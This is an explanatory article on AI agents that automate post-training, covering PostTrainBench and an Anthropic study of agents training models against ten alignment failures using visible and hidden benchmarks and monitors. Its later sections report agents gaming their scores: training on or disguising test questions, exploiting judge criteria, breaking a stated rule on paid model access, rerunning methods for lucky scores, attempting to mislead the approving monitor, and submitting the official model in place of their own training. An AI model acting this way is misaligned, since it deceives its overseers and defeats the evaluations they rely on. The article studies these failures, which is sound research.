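Processor time for a ten-hour session costs up to $30. Model fees for Opus 4.6 were $600 to $750, apparently for all 28 tasks, or about $25 per session. Opus 4.6 usually wrote three to eight versions of its training script per session, so each version cost about $6 to $19 in processor time and model fees.

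### Judged and checkable targets side by side

In these results, the range of progress on the judged benchmarks overlaps with the range on the others. Opus 4.6 closed 9% of the gap between untrained and official models in creative writing and 28% in health advice, compared with 12% in competition maths, 20% in Python and 89% in function calls.

Newer agents do better on both kinds of target. *TrainExplorer* (2026) proposes a more structured way for agents to explore and reports results for several agents on a single small pretrained model. The overall score also includes competition maths and science questions, which the table omits.

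| Trained by | Overall | Writing (judged) | Health (judged) | Function calls | School maths | Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No one | 4.5 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 21.1 | 6.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.5 | 13.6 | 27.5 | 93.5 | 75.0 | 56.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 30.8 | 37.2 | 32.6 | 47.0 | 51.5 | 29.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 30.3 | 28.5 | 34.9 | 0.0 | 76.4 | 58.9 |
| Official version | 44.8 | 49.2 | 29.6 | 84.0 | 82.2 | 70.1 |

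Opus 4.8 closed three-quarters of the gap in creative writing but half of it in school maths, while GPT-5.6 Sol closed 27% in writing and 88% in maths. Agents can evidently raise scores even on tasks without an answer key, such as creative writing. Single results are unreliable, though. In Rank and colleagues' data, GPT-5.2's score for function calls had a standard deviation of 41 points between runs, so Kimi K3's zero may be one failed attempt.

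Two agents beat the official version on health advice, where answers are judged rather than checked against a known solution. For PostTrainBench, Rank and colleagues selected 245 health conversations from a larger set, choosing those whose criteria reward completeness and include at most two that deduct points. A model can therefore gain many points, and risk few, by mentioning everything remotely relevant. The agents' models may give better advice than the official one, or they may just cover more of the criteria. A maths score can also rise because of memorized questions or a better answer format, but a long answer still fails if its total is wrong.

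The agents that Rank and colleagues studied almost never trained against a judge. All relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning. Only the Claude agents used reinforcement learning, and they rewarded correct answers to maths, science and coding questions. One agent tried direct preference optimization once for creative writing. The judge's score influenced which experiments an agent kept, but it wasn't the reward in training, where over-optimization is a greater risk.

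Several groups now build systems to score higher on PostTrainBench. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes two of these systems. DataMaster organizes the search for training data as a tree of alternatives, and AutoTrainess gives the agent explicit steps for planning, training, evaluation and record-keeping. RSI-Dojo generates post-training tasks so that a model can learn from the records of earlier attempts. If agents learn from attempts that a flawed judge scored highly, they may come to prefer experiments that exploit the flaw.

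### Ten safety problems with hidden tests

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), an Anthropic study from August, includes the hidden measures that PostTrainBench lacks. Teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked on ten kinds of bad behaviour, one at a time, for up to 48 hours each. They trained open chat models with two to seven billion parameters.

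| Problem | Behaviour | Scores the agents saw | Hidden benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's stated belief | Three tests of answers, feedback and personal advice | Repeated pushback over several turns |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | Three kinds of attack | Another kind of attack |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in data | Hijacking and extraction attacks | An agent using tools |
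| Power seeking | Does harm for needless advantage | Text-adventure games and a separate test | Other games |
| Deception | States what it knows to be false | Three parts of one honesty test | A different test of incentives to deceive |
| Hallucination | Makes claims its source doesn't support | Tests of answers based on documents | Checking edited summaries |
| Social bias | Lets a person's group shape the text | Reference letters, biographies, racial stereotypes | Scenes with two people |
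| Privacy violation | Reveals personal information | Three privacy tests | Questions on EU data protection law |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy for the goal | Choices about scores, tampering with criteria | Reward against ethics in games |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently without knowing | Tests of confidence and abstention | Science questions |

Some of these benchmarks have fixed rules for scoring, while others use a model judge. For each one, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

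share closed = (score − untrained score) / (1 − untrained score).

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares. If a method closes 60%, 50% and 40% of the gap on three benchmarks, it scores 49%. If it closes 90% on two and nothing on the third, it scores zero, so an agent can't do well by exploiting one weak benchmark.

Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one Nvidia H200 processor. Before training, the agent had to describe the method in a short paper. A monitor, also Opus 4.8, read the code and rejected methods that used benchmark data or learned from a stronger model's answers. The agents had the names of the visible benchmarks but not the questions. They posted their results on a forum that the whole team could read.

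The agents had no access to several of the checks. The hidden benchmark's data belonged to a separate user account that they couldn't open. The researchers also tried the methods on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. Finally, they used Petri, an auditing tool in which an auditor model invents a situation and talks to the model under test, and a judge model scores the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 (safe) to 10. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both auditor and judge.

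### Whether the gains held

The visible score rose for all ten problems, and the top method on the agents' leaderboard also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark every time. For the audits and the larger models, Chen and colleagues chose the leading method that did best on the hidden benchmark. Because they used that benchmark to choose, Petri is the cleaner test. The chosen methods improved on the untrained models in almost every case on Petri.

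Petri scores didn't keep pace with the visible ones. For two of the problems, the researchers audited methods from different parts of the leaderboard:

| Position on leaderboard | Deception, audit score | Prompt injection, audit score |
|---|---|---|
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| About the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

On deception, the winner was no safer than a method from the middle of the leaderboard, and with a score of 5.7 out of 10, it still behaved badly in many conversations. The audit detected little improvement between the middle of the leaderboard and the top. Chen and colleagues leave the reason open. Optimizing for the visible benchmarks may not improve behavior any further, or models this small may not be able to behave much better.

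In another run, the researchers let the agents train a method only if a judge considered it novel enough. On sycophancy, the winning method got a higher visible score than the ordinary run's, but it did worse in the audit and was barely safer than the untrained model. On power seeking, the winning method matched the ordinary run's visible score and was much safer. A team that saw only the visible scores couldn't have told these two results apart.

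How well the agents' methods generalize depends heavily on how many benchmarks the agents can see. When Chen and colleagues gave a team only one prompt-injection benchmark, its best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark, but −12% and 2% on the two that the team would normally have seen. They repeated the test on jailbreaks with three teams of eight agents, which trained and scored 453 methods in total. Each team saw one benchmark and raised its score on it, but the average change on the refusal benchmarks they hadn't seen was close to zero.

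A model can also score well on a jailbreak benchmark by refusing everything. In these single-benchmark runs, a separate check rejected methods that made the model refuse too many harmless requests. On HarmBench, which relies on a model judge for scoring, the rejected methods had closed 80% of the gap, compared with 29% for the accepted ones, so without the check the agents would have selected models that refused too much. One rejected method left the model answering only 6% of harmless requests, far below the required 58%.

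The claim that the methods preserved the models' general abilities is weaker. A method failed the capability check only if its score on one of three tests (general knowledge, school maths or following instructions) fell by more than the error margin, which was roughly 11 to 13 points. Scores for following instructions fell for all ten reported methods, in five cases by 9.5 to 12 points. Each drop was within its margin, but it is unlikely that all ten scores fell by chance. For a chat assistant, that could be a large loss in exchange for better behaviour on one problem.

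### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also used Surge AI to collect 30 ideas from 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety. The ideas covered seven of the ten problems. Each person had up to eight hours to write down a training method, and the study's team then implemented it and scored it the same way as the agents' methods.

After an average of 6.4 hours of searching, the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap, while the human researchers closed 20%, according to Anthropic's summary.

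Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the human researchers never saw a result and couldn't revise their ideas. The scoring makes that a severe handicap, since an idea that works on two benchmarks but slightly lowers a third scores zero, and only the agents could see that score and repair the method. On three of the seven problems, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero.

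The deception results suggest that revision explains much of the difference. The best human idea and the agents' best method shared the basic approach of training the model to give the same honest answer under pressure as it gives to a neutral question. The agents added refinements, such as pairs of examples that differ only in whether a planted statement is true.

The agents' result is also the best of about 150 noisy scores. If all 150 methods were equally good, the top score would be about 2.6 standard errors too high. With four benchmarks of 200 questions and an untrained score of 50%, that comes to roughly 10 points. Luck could therefore determine which of two close scores is higher, but it can't explain a gap of 65 points. The researchers add that people at leading laboratories, with more time and stronger incentives, might have had better ideas.

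Starting from a human idea didn't help the agents either. Thirty runs that began with one did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. But the agents in both groups had access to the same survey of published research, so they already had many human ideas to draw on.

An agent costs about $4 an hour in model fees. A team of five running for 48 hours therefore costs up to $960, or around $6 for each of 150 scored methods. Processor time for training and evaluation adds a few dollars. One human idea cost up to $1,200 at the study's rate of $150 an hour.

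Anthropic had reported a similar advantage in an earlier study, announced in April 2026 in *Automated Alignment Researchers*. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents look for ways to train a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision, and found that the agents outperformed human researchers. According to a third-party summary, *Anthropic's Automated Alignment Researchers*, nine agents recovered 97% of the performance gap in five days, while two people recovered 23% in seven days. The summary puts the total cost at $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

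### How agents exploited their scores

Agents in both PostTrainBench and Anthropic's August study broke the rules to raise their scores. In PostTrainBench, a separate model checked each run's code for violations, and flagged runs received only the untrained model's score. In the later round of tests, it flagged contaminated training data 23 times, across five agents. Some agents trained directly on the test questions. Others copied questions into their scripts and presented them as synthetic examples, or studied which questions the model had failed and wrote training data to match. One agent gave up on training and submitted the official model.

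Benchmarks scored by model judges gave agents additional ways to cheat. One agent read the health benchmark's marking criteria and wrote training examples to satisfy them. Another, working on creative writing, noted that it was not allowed to generate training data through the scoring tool's paid access to OpenAI's models. It did so anyway about four and a half hours later, after several failed attempts. Rank and colleagues think the rule was probably no longer in the text the agent could see.

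Opus 4.6 was the best agent but also had the most flags, 12 in 84 runs. Rank and colleagues infer that more capable agents break rules more often. But Gemini 3.1 Pro, the second-best agent, had no flags, so differences between developers' training may matter as much as capability.

In Anthropic's study, a second monitor read the agents' full records, including their reasoning, and identified cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance, much as a developer can enter identical copies of a model in an arena. Ten involved training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and eight involved attempts to mislead the monitor that approved the code. Only one of the 39 reached the top three of its leaderboard, and it was a rerun of a method that already worked and happened to score higher.

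The agents never had the test questions, so they couldn't cheat in the simplest way seen in PostTrainBench. That probably explains part of the lower rate, though the two studies also define cheating differently. The 2.4% counts only what the monitor found, and the monitor depended partly on agents writing down their intentions, as when one described rerunning a method as "just a lottery". Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

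### Using the audit itself as the target

Chen and colleagues used Petri as a hidden test in their main experiments, but in others they made it the score to optimize, so the whole task depended on a judge. In these, the agent, Claude Sonnet 5, worked on an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. It could change only the training data and had to reduce all ten problems together. They rejected any solution that made the model refuse more harmless requests or become more aware that it was being tested.

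Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. That solution used around 2,400 training examples, which is surprisingly few, since published training recipes for open models use hundreds of thousands of preference pairs.

But the comparison relies on the audit that the agent was optimizing. The released model's training had broader aims, and the audit covers only ten problems. Without a second measure, it's unclear how much of the 65% would remain with another auditor or in ordinary use. The agent, the model it trained, and the auditor and judge used in the main experiments all came from Anthropic, so they may share blind spots.

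Anthropic's fellows had published a similar system in March. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that fine-tunes models to reduce sycophancy, political bias and one type of jailbreak. The agent lowered failure rates on safety tests for those problems and did better than methods that don't adapt to earlier results.

### Deciding what counts as better

An optimist can point to the results on the ten safety problems. The agents could see several benchmarks for each problem, and what they found also worked on a hidden benchmark, in nearly all the audits and on larger models. Guidance from experienced researchers didn't improve the search. The optimist would conclude that a laboratory can automate post-training by giving agents several different scores and keeping others hidden, and that adding more tests and judges will catch most of what still goes wrong.

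The same study also relied on many decisions that people made beforehand. They chose the ten problems and looked through about 25 questions and 25 answers from each candidate benchmark to check that it measured the intended behaviour. They picked hidden tests with the same underlying cause as the visible ones, and they anticipated that agents would teach models to refuse too much. Chen and colleagues propose that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine the results. They first published the study as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures.

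*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that alignment research includes many vague tasks that are hard to supervise. Even if agents aren't trying to deceive anyone, their work on these tasks may contain systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice, and a laboratory could then be confident in an unsafe model. Extra judges may also miss these errors, since Liu and colleagues' Llama model also deceived a judge that wasn't used in its training.

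The evidence favours the optimist for a problem as well defined as prompt injection, because a model either follows the planted instruction or doesn't. It is much harder to build a hidden test for the quality of a chat answer. A second judge may share the first one's biases, which would make the agents' methods appear to generalize even if they didn't. A team could instead use a panel of its own users as the hidden test and have them compare the original model with the agents' final choice. Those users would have to notice flaws that no benchmark had anticipated, and the models' over-refusal would have been one of these if nobody had thought to check for it.
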